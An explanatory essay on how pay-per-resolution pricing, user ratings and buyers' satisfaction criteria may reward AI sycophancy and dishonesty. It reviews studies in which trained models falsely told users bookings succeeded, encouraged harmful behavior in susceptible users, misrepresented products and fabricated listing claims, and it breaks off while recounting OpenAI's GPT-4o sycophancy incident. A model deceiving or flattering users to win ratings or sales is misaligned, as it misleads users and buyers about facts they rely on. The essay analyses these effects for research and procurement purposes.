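Some contracts tie a vendor's revenue to a measure of success. Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, answers customers' questions by chat, email or phone. A business that uses it pays $0.99 for each case that Fin resolves. According to Fin's pricing page, a case is resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A case counts as resolved if the customer doesn't reply for 24 hours after Fin's last answer.

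Suppose a customer's parcel never arrived, and Fin wrongly tells her she can't have a refund. She closes the chat in annoyance and never shops there again. A day later, the case counts as an "assumed resolution" and the shop owes $0.99. According to the pricing page, the shop pays when a frustrated customer leaves.

Several rules limit this. The shop doesn't pay if Fin detects the customer's frustration and passes her to a person, or if she goes silent after Fin has only asked a clarifying question. If she returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge, but this rule doesn't mention a customer who phones instead. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the shop still pays if a customer asks for a person but goes silent while Fin is collecting her details.

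Two hypothetical versions of such an agent illustrate the effect on a vendor's revenue. Each handles 1,000 conversations and answers 600 customers correctly. The cautious version tells the other 400 that it has no answer and passes them to staff. The confident version gives those 400 a plausible wrong answer, and 150 then ask for a person, 50 return later and 200 give up.

| | Cautious version | Confident version |
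|---|---|---|
| Customers helped by the agent | 600 | 600 |
| Customers who give up | 0 | 200 |
| Cases counted as resolved | 600 | 800 |
| Vendor's revenue | $594 | $792 |
| Staff cost, at $5 per case passed on | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Shop's total cost | $2,594 | $1,792 |

The vendor earns $198 more from the confident version, and the shop's visible costs fall by $802. The shop is still worse off if it loses more than about $4 in profit on each customer who gives up, but that loss doesn't appear on the bill, so both might conclude that the confident version is better.

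The shop could find the problem by reading a sample of cases marked resolved, because a quarter of the confident version's cases would be failures. It could also ask to pay only for confirmed resolutions, but then the vendor would earn nothing from satisfied customers who leave without confirming. Fin's pricing offers a partial remedy. A business can set up a procedure that ends by passing the customer to a person, and Intercom earns $0.99 when Fin completes it, the same as when Fin resolves the case itself.

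### From a price to a training target

Intercom is also a buyer, because it long used other companies' models to write Fin's answers. OpenAI describes in a customer story how Intercom split live conversations between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 to compare their resolution rates and customer satisfaction. Anthropic gives a similar account that also includes answer accuracy. Intercom therefore chose between developers partly on the measure its own customers paid for. This is a selection effect, since Intercom was choosing between finished models.

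Intercom then began training its own models. Fin announced the goal of an agent that "learns from every successful resolution". In 2026, Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* introduced a model that had replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in writing most of Fin's answers. Intercom started with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and adapt. It then trained the model using reinforcement learning based on "real resolution outcomes", according to VentureBeat. Customers still pay $0.99 per resolution.

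Intercom appears to train for a measure that its buyers also pay for. But it adapts another company's model for one job, so this is not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trains general models this way.

The risk to honesty depends on the reward signal, which neither Intercom's announcement nor VentureBeat's report describes in detail. If every assumed resolution earned a reward, training would favor the confident version in the example. VentureBeat reports that Intercom taught the model to tell whether an issue is resolved or the customer is still frustrated, which should reduce this risk.

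Intercom's results don't suggest that honesty suffered. In its tests, Apex had a resolution rate of 73.1 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for GPT-5.4, and 65 percent fewer hallucinations than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The next version, according to Fin, had 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions and 16.5 percent fewer hallucinations than the first. Confirmed resolutions are a stricter measure because they exclude customers who leave without saying anything.

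In terms of the multitask model, work on resolution and work on accuracy may have helped each other. But Intercom had a commercial reason to work on both, since it lists hallucinations, speed and cost among the factors that matter a lot to its buyers. A count of hallucinations would also miss some failures, such as when Fin correctly quotes the refund policy to a customer who asked where her parcel was. The shop still pays Intercom if she gives up.

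## Controlled experiments: models optimized for approval or sales

Outsiders can't tell exactly what behavior Intercom's reward signal encouraged. In an experiment, researchers can choose the signal, train a model on it and see what changes. Several teams have done this with simulated ratings or sales. Others have put models in a simulated market without further training, but no team used a buyer's score sheet.

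### How ratings can produce sycophancy

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot for help with a tax return and wrongly says that delivery charges are never taxable. The chatbot writes two answers, one that corrects the mistake and one that goes along with it. If 60 of 100 raters pick the agreeable answer, the reward model scores such answers higher, and reinforcement learning makes them more common.

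Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much more common. In their analysis, training pulls the model toward high scores but also holds it close to its original behavior. A number called β describes how strongly training favors the scores. In the simplest case, all agreeable answers get one score and all corrections get another. If *a* is the share of raters who prefer the agreeable answer, then:

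new odds of agreeing = old odds × (a / (1 − a))^β

The table shows what happens to a model that originally agreed with the mistake in 30 percent of its answers.

| Raters who prefer the agreeable answer | Model agrees after weak training (β = 1) | Model agrees after strong training (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 76% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 22% | 5% |

A preference held by a modest majority of raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model. But the same procedure nearly eliminates the habit if a modest majority prefers corrections.

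Training also produces little sycophancy if the original model almost never agrees with the mistake. If the model agrees in one answer in 1,000, the strong training in the top row would raise the rate to less than 1 percent. Real scores vary from answer to answer, which can make the outcome harder to predict. Shapira and colleagues show that a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy under strong training, even if corrections score higher on average.

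### Do raters reward agreement?

Much of the early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 label the differences between answers in 15,000 pairs that people had compared for Anthropic, then checked which differences predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

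Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They had it score answers to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable answer higher 45 percent of the time. To make each agreeable answer convincing, the team had selected it from 4,096 attempts, so an ordinary flattering answer would probably score lower.

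Optimizing for this reward model had mixed effects. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and it became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes as training continued. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

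Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) later examined where the behavior starts. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, they tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, while every version with further training did so at least sometimes. The further training includes training on example answers as well as on preferences, so the result doesn't establish that ratings are the cause. Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

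A buyer may need more than one test for sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three kinds that look very similar in a model's answers but involve different internal processes, so reducing one kind may leave the others in place. It is also unclear how well any of these measurements match people's own sense of being flattered. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had not evaluated this.

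### Training on thumbs-up ratings

A thumbs-up comes from the person who asked the question, whereas paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's. This makes a thumbs-up more like the satisfaction scores employees give in a pilot. OpenAI has used thumbs-up ratings in training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on user feedback could affect Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones, then repeated the process with new conversations.

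In one setting, a simulated user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. These users tended to rate the model badly when it told them about the error. After training, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. A short pilot could reward the same lie if employees filled in the satisfaction survey before they discovered they had no ticket.

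In another setting, users described problems such as drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged the harmful behavior. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and to encourage harmful behavior only with them. An average satisfaction score would hardly show this. If 2 percent of a department's employees were similarly susceptible, a pilot with 50 employees would have a 36 percent chance of including no susceptible ones.

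Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards:

- **Adding safety data:** They mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75 percent of the data. This did little to stop the harmful encouragement, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A buyer who relied on those tests would have thought the model was safer than it was.
- **Filtering the conversations:** They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

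The researchers designed these simulated users to reward bad behavior. The experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real people give them. Harmful behavior also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect wasn't limited to one small model.

### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used competition instead of ratings. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for politicians and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive but stay true to the source material.

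For each product, politician or article, a model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discarded the losing version and trained the model to imitate the winning one. Text feedback also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions.

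El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new items for each job, using GPT-4o to look for five problems. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem.

| Model | Problem | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Qwen | Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Qwen | Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
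| Qwen | Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Qwen | Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Llama | Misrepresentation in sales | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Llama | Populism in elections | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Llama | Disinformation in elections | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Llama | Unsafe encouragement in posts | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Llama | Disinformation in posts | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

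After training, 18 of the 20 rates were higher. The two that fell were both for Llama's disinformation in social media posts.

The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing that El and Zou report in their abstract is Llama's increase from 2.28 to 2.60 percent under text feedback, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The abstract pairs it with a 6.3 percent increase in sales, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning, under which misrepresentation rose only to 2.41 percent. El and Zou ran their check three times. In two of the runs, Llama's rate was 2.54 percent both before and after text feedback, so the whole increase comes from the other run.

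Other results are stronger. The rate of disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled under text feedback, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, and the result varied little between runs. But the disinformation check only tested whether a message contained numbers that weren't in the source. It caught real errors, such as a post that gave a death toll of 80 when the article said at least 78, but it would also flag a correct figure from elsewhere. The populism check searched for phrases such as "take back", which aren't necessarily dishonest.

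The results also depended on the audience. The first audience consisted of character sketches, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. With a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, 13 of the 20 rates rose and seven fell. Misrepresentation in sales rose in all four cases, as it had with the first audience, though some of the increases were small compared with the variation between runs. Before either audience had influenced it, Llama's rate of disinformation in posts was 7.78 percent in the first set of tests and 5.86 percent in the second, a difference almost as large as the biggest fall after training.

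It is also uncertain whether the pursuit of sales caused the extra misrepresentation. With the first audience, Qwen's trained versions won barely more than half of their contests against the untrained model, yet they misrepresented products more often. Training a model on its own pitches may have increased misrepresentation regardless of which pitches won. El and Zou could have tested this by training another copy on randomly chosen pitches.

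Thirty-eight people also chose between pitches, as a check on whether real people shared the simulated customers' taste. Across 925 choices, they preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback to the untrained model's pitch 56.2 percent of the time. This suggests that training on simulated customers can make a pitch more persuasive to real ones, but it doesn't show that false claims were the reason.

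### Honesty instructions and penalties

A buyer or marketplace usually can't retrain a seller's model, but it can set rules. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of rule on AI agents that wrote product listings: instructions to be honest and penalties for sellers that drew complaints. The researchers used four existing models without training them. They measured fabrication as the share of an agent's added claims that were not true of its product.

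When the agents were under pressure to compete, 63 to 80 percent of the added claims were false even with a standard instruction to list only genuine features. The researchers then tried six wordings of the instruction, from a polite request to a checklist. When they also told agents that their only objective was to beat competitors, fabrication ranged from 43 to 93 percent, compared with 82 to 99 percent without any honesty instruction. A warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty worked best on two models, cutting fabrication to 48 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the rate remained at 81 percent for Gemma and 72 percent for Llama.

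These agents had conflicting instructions. In a second version of the competitive pressure, they were told to ignore "generic disclaimers", which an agent could take to include the honesty instruction. The high rates are therefore better evidence of how easily a seller's instructions can override a request for honesty than of how often a model lies without such pressure.

The penalty lowered a seller's star rating, which reduced its sales. Since a marketplace often can't check whether a claim is true, the penalty used only the complaint rate, *D*:

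loss of rating = c × (1 + 3.6r) × (D − 0.075), or zero if D is below 0.075

Here *c* sets the overall strength and *r* is the seller's current rating on a scale from 0 to 1. An honest seller would lose nothing if 5 percent of its customers complained by mistake. If 20 percent complained, a top-rated seller would lose 4.6 times as much as one with the lowest rating. The penalty is harsher on trusted sellers because customers are less likely to question their claims.

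This protected customers partly by sending fewer of them to dishonest sellers, but the penalty alone barely changed what the sellers wrote. Fabrication fell sharply only when the researchers also responded to a drop in an agent's rating with a note saying that something it had changed was hurting it and telling it to reverse the change. When the lesson stayed in the agent's instructions for later rounds, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note sent at the same times had almost no effect.

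Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents became honest out of self-interest, but some of the improvement could be obedience. The note directly ordered the agents to undo their last change, and every agent that received the note was also penalized.

For a buyer, the result suggests that lost business may not be enough to change a vendor's behavior if the vendor doesn't work out why it lost. In the simulation, the penalty also stopped working when misled customers didn't complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones.

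### When descriptions stop being useful

Tang and colleagues put AI sellers under much less pressure. Their simulated markets illustrate how a market for lemons can arise. The markets used ten real tools for collecting data from Amazon and ten for Instagram. Each tool had an AI agent that could rewrite the tool's description and was told only to get the tool selected more often. Buyer agents chose a tool from the descriptions alone. The researchers had already run every tool, so they knew which ones could answer each of the 360 questions on each platform.

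The experiment covered 20 markets, with five seller models and two buyer agents. Descriptions came to claim more features in every market, but the exaggeration stayed mild in 16 of them. In those 16, buyers' final success rate was at most seven percentage points lower than with the vendors' own descriptions, and in 11 it was higher. Longer lists of features often helped buyers choose between capable tools.

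Gemini 3.8 Flash was the seller in all four severe cases. These agents copied popular competitors until the descriptions looked alike, and buyers began choosing whichever tool came first in the list. On Amazon, buyers' success rate fell from almost 90 percent to about 30 percent, close to what random choice would achieve. The best tool's share of customers fell from about 63 percent to 11 percent.

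One tool in these markets was a database of contact details for Amazon sellers, which could not answer any of the questions. No buyer chose it while its description was accurate. When its agent began presenting it as a tool for product data, buyers chose it as many as 53 times in a round. The agent twice went back to describing it as a seller database, and both times buyers stopped choosing it.

An honesty instruction worked well here, unlike in the study by Yang and colleagues. The table shows the results for Gemini sellers on Amazon with Claude Code as the buyer.

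| Instruction to sellers | Buyers' success | Claims per description that the seller's own evidence didn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Get selected more often | 41% | 3.9 |
| Get selected more often, but describe only what the tool returns | 94% | 0.8 |
| Revenue depends entirely on being selected | 30% | 5.4 |

The two studies used different models, and Tang and colleagues did not combine the honesty instruction with pressure to win at all costs. A buyer can't count on a vendor to include such an instruction anyway.

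Buying in this market resembles buying on the basis of vendors' unchecked statements, such as the FactSheets that many vendors filled with vague answers. Even a brief pilot would have exposed the contact database. Tang and colleagues suggest that marketplaces publish records of what each tool actually returns, which would let vendors of better tools prove their quality.

### How close these experiments are to procurement

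| Study | Was a model trained? | Who rewarded it? | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Yes, Claude 2 | Human raters, through a reward model that also used AI judgments | Answers for users |
| Williams and colleagues | Yes, small open models | Simulated users | Advice and help for users |
| El and Zou | Yes, small open models | Simulated customers, voters and readers | Sales pitches, speeches and posts |
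| Yang and colleagues | No | Simulated customers | Product listings |
| Tang and colleagues | No | AI buyer agents | Tool descriptions |

The simulated buyers are a poor stand-in for a procurement team because they read two pitches and have no mandatory requirements, score sheet or pilot. A real team might catch a false claim that a simulated customer rewards. But Ontario's evaluators often accepted vendors' statements without checking them, so the simulations may be fairly realistic for criteria judged that way.

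Another weakness is that El and Zou used small models and trained them for one short round on a single objective, whereas a large developer combines many objectives and tests the result before release. A stronger model might be better at following the instruction to stay truthful, or better at finding claims that customers won't question. Tang and colleagues used much newer models, and their results suggest that models from different developers can behave very differently under the same incentive.

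The most important distinction is between a sales pitch and advice. An agent that exaggerates a product misleads people outside its company, while a department that buys an assistant wants accurate answers for its own employees. El and Zou did not test whether their trained models also became less honest when answering ordinary questions. A vendor could use such a model to write its bid and still sell a tool that runs on a more honest one. Williams and colleagues studied a closer case because their models dealt directly with users, but the models' reward came from individual conversations, not from a purchase.

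### What a closer experiment would look like

A closer experiment would train an assistant on buyers' scores. Researchers could ask procurement staff to run pilots of many versions of a call-center tool and score each one on a real score sheet. They could then train a reward model to predict those scores from the tool's answers, and use it to train four copies of the same open model:

- The first copy gets rewards based on a sheet that covers speed and user satisfaction.
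- The second gets rewards based on the same sheet, with added points for correct answers and a deduction for wrong ones.
- The third gets rewards based on employees' thumbs-up ratings of individual answers.
- The fourth gets the first copy's scores, shuffled at random among the answers.

If the first copy became less honest than the fourth, the likely cause would be the buyers' criteria rather than training itself. Comparing the first two copies would show whether scoring for accuracy prevents the loss of honesty. The third would show whether a score sheet affects a model the same way ratings do, and therefore how far the evidence on sycophancy applies to procurement.

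The researchers could test each copy on new questions and count how often it gives unfounded answers, admits ignorance, drops a correct answer when a user objects, and gives dangerous advice. Some questions should come from outside the call center's work, to show whether any dishonesty spreads beyond that work. The researchers should also train each copy several times, since two runs with the same rewards can turn out differently.

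Detecting a small change in a rare behavior takes many test questions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a test would need about 36,000 independent answers from each copy. For a rise as large as the one in Qwen's posts, about 500 would be enough. El and Zou used 1,024 items.

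## Choice experiments: whether users prefer agreeable models

A buyer that scores tools on user satisfaction, as the government pilots did, favors sycophantic ones only if users are more satisfied with a model that agrees with them. The results of two large studies published in 2026 seem to conflict on this question. Participants in both were members of the public, not employees or procurement staff.

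### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how often 11 models took the user's side. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

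The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the person had done, and the other disapproved.

Participants rated the quality of the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher. They also trusted the endorsing model 6 to 9 percent more and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. Yet its advice was arguably worse for them. After the live chats, people who had talked to the endorsing model were 25 percent more convinced they had been right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants often called the endorsing model "objective" or "honest", so a buyer can't detect sycophancy just by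 asking users whether a tool is honest.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected from random choice. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

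In a three-week experiment by the same team, people assigned to the sycophantic version kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people with the neutral version did. They also became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). If employees respond the same way, a longer pilot would not correct a satisfaction score that sycophancy had raised.

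### Advice about economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people making decisions common in economics experiments. Each person did ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or deciding how many tedious counting jobs to accept at 25 cents each. Many of the tasks had a correct answer or real money at stake.

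Participants read the task and said which way they were leaning. In about a third of cases they then decided alone, and in the rest they first talked for a few minutes to one of two chatbots. The baseline chatbot had instructions to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic one had an added instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic. Sixty-two percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic version. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further in the direction they already favored.

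Conlon and Schwardmann found that the baseline chatbot moved people's choices away from the direction they were leaning. They measured choices in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's choices normally vary on a task. Among people who decided alone, those leaning toward a high choice ended up 1.03 standard deviations above those leaning toward a low one. The chatbot moved the high group down by 0.113 and the low group up by 0.103, which narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

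A chatbot can favor the user's view and still moderate it. In one transcript, a participant was leaning toward accepting many counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that this could raise the participant's earnings but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected, a problem the participant had not mentioned. The more sycophantic chatbot raised fewer such objections, and its effect on the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

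After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. The researchers put one of these choices into effect for a randomly selected 1 percent of participants, so each choice could have consequences. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, so the researchers could compare the effect of sycophancy with that of a newer model.

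| Measure | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

People liked the more sycophantic version very slightly less on all three measures, and the drop in demand could be anywhere from zero to about three percentage points. This is good evidence that people didn't strongly want extra sycophancy, but only weak evidence that they disliked it. Switching to the newer model raised approval by more than extra sycophancy lowered it, so a developer seeking better ratings on tasks like these would have had little reason to add sycophancy.

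### Whether models are becoming more sycophantic

If users or buyers were steadily pushing developers toward flattery, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with the 60 opening messages from their experiment, one for each leaning on each task. They sent the messages to 54 other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI. Another AI model then counted the considerations for and against the user's leaning in each reply.

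Every model raised more supporting considerations than opposing ones. Thirty-five of the 54 were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the added instruction. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but from 2024 onward the upward trend was small and could easily be due to chance. Even if the trend were real, models would take about ten years at that rate to become as sycophantic as the version with the added instruction.

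The test covers only first replies about economic decisions. It also leaves out the newest models, because the study appeared in May 2026. In about a quarter of cases, the rater found no considerations on either side and the researchers counted the reply as evenly balanced, which could hide some differences between models.

A flat trend is also hard to interpret. Developers may already have reached the level of agreement that users like, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. Pressure toward flattery could also have continued while developers worked to make models less flattering, particularly after OpenAI had to withdraw its GPT-4o update. The trend is evidence only against strong pressure that developers did nothing to resist. It can't separate the influence of business customers from that of consumers, because the models serve both.

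### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that the studies compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared a model that endorsed the user with one that disapproved. They acknowledge the lack of a neutral version as a limitation; when they tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which already favored the user, with one that favored the user even more. Both results would make sense if people prefer ordinary agreement to criticism but gain nothing from further flattery.

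Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a wider range of behavior in one experiment by comparing four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful, the baseline had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer.

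| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective version, on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 |

Satisfaction was higher with the baseline than with the objective version, but the baseline did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could not have detected differences as small as those Conlon and Schwardmann found, so it can't show whether satisfaction peaks at a middle level of agreement or levels off.

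*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a possible reason for the leveling off. It breaks sycophancy into several parts and finds that people view a model's excitement favorably, but not its obsequiousness. Stronger instructions to flatter may make the model more obsequious.

It also matters whether people like the agreement or only the friendly tone. If they like the tone, a developer could satisfy them with polite corrections without making the model less honest. Naveed and Fain could not separate the two effects. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their versions the same instructions on tone, and most people still chose the version that agreed, which suggests that agreement itself has some appeal. But their neutral version went through an extra step that removed affirming language, so it may have felt colder than an ordinary chatbot.

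The subject of the conversation may also explain some of the difference. People may hope to hear that a quarrel was someone else's fault, but they want the right number when estimating the tax on a bonus. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants asked for AI help more often on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones. The two researchers also caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects where a person's identity or ego is involved. However, people in Naveed and Fain's experiment gave the objective version lower ratings even though they were discussing policy, not a private quarrel.

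Whether a choice had real consequences probably explains less. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ratings without consequences showed a preference in the same direction as the choice that had them. A choice that might take effect is still usually better evidence than telling a researcher that you would use a chatbot again, because you don't have to act on what you say.

A satisfaction criterion would then mainly preserve the sycophancy that models already have. Suppose a buyer gives up to 40 points for satisfaction and 20 for accuracy, and uses the results from Naveed and Fain. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the baseline. If a rating of 1 earns nothing and a rating of 5 earns full marks, the objective version gets 27.6 points for satisfaction and 16.4 for accuracy under pressure, a total of 44. The baseline gets 34.1 and 11.9, a total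 of 46, although it gave up many more correct answers. Accuracy would have to be worth about 29 points for the objective version to match the baseline. The example is only illustrative because the ratings and the accuracy figures come from different tasks.

### When the user, the buyer and the person harmed are different people

In these experiments, the person who rated the chatbot usually had something to lose from bad advice. But at work, the person who uses the tool, the person who decides to buy it, and the person who suffers from its mistakes may all be different.

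| Setting | Who rates the tool | Who chooses it | Who bears an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal conflict | The user | The user | The user and the other person in the conflict |
| Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks | The participant | The participant | Mostly the participant, often through lower pay |
| California's tax call center | Call-center agents | The department | The caller |
| Ontario's AI scribes | The clinician | The clinician, often from the province's list | The patient |

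Suppose call-center agents use a tool to check 1,000 of their own answers, of which 100 are wrong. An agreeable tool confirms them all, while a more candid one flags 80 of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 20 of the right ones. Checking each flagged answer takes an agent three minutes, so the candid tool adds five hours of work, or $150 at $30 an hour. If each wrong answer costs a caller $40, the candid tool saves callers $3,200. Agents who never hear from those callers might reasonably prefer the agreeable tool, and a department that measured only staff satisfaction and time saved would buy it.

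Employees could also be less attracted to agreement than the public is, since few people care as much about being right on a sales tax question as in a quarrel with a friend. Some employees also discover errors quickly. A programmer whose code fails its tests has a reason to dislike a tool that praised the code, but a manager may not learn for a year that a plan the tool praised was weak.

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked AI answers to cases by how much they would rely on them. They trusted some wrong answers and distrusted some correct ones, though they made fewer of these mistakes with a model that used tools and showed its reasoning. The experiment did not vary how agreeable the models were, so it shows only that a professional's trust is a poor substitute for checking the answers.

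Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price, then had them consult either ChatGPT or their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found gains in accuracy. Sycophancy may not be why the ChatGPT users did worse, since the Nvidia experiment didn't measure sycophancy or which adviser the managers preferred.

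No published experiment appears to have tested whether employees or professional buyers prefer agreeable models. The closest is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that has not yet reported results. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the researchers plan to vary two kinds of sycophancy separately, moving a factual answer toward the user's belief and using a flattering tone. They want to know whether different people benefit from different levels of sycophancy. For example, a nervous new employee might need encouragement, while an experienced manager might want only the facts.

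The division of roles also makes it unclear who should fix the problem. Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that providers have a reason to keep chatbots agreeable because users return to chatbots that agree with them. They also argue that responsibility is spread across developers, the companies that deploy the models, and regulators. In a workplace, there is also a buyer, who may see only an average satisfaction score.

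That buyer could use a pilot to find out what its own staff prefer. It could randomly give half of them a version instructed to correct their mistakes, then compare the two groups' satisfaction and the number of errors in a sample of their work. The two versions could run on the same model. Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot much more sycophantic by adding one sentence, and Naveed and Fain's objective instructions raised accuracy under pressure from 60 to 82 percent. A vendor could therefore make its tool more or less sycophantic by rewriting the system prompt, without retraining the model.

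## Developers' own accounts and public test results

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o more agreeable by changing how it trained the model. Its two posts about the change make this the best-documented case of users' approval influencing how a developer trained a widely used model. The users were people chatting with ChatGPT, and OpenAI doesn't mention business customers' requirements in either post.

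### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made them. Engineers often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. In reinforcement learning, they used several reward signals, each with its own weight. OpenAI wanted the signals to reflect whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users liked it.

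In its April update, OpenAI changed how it used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

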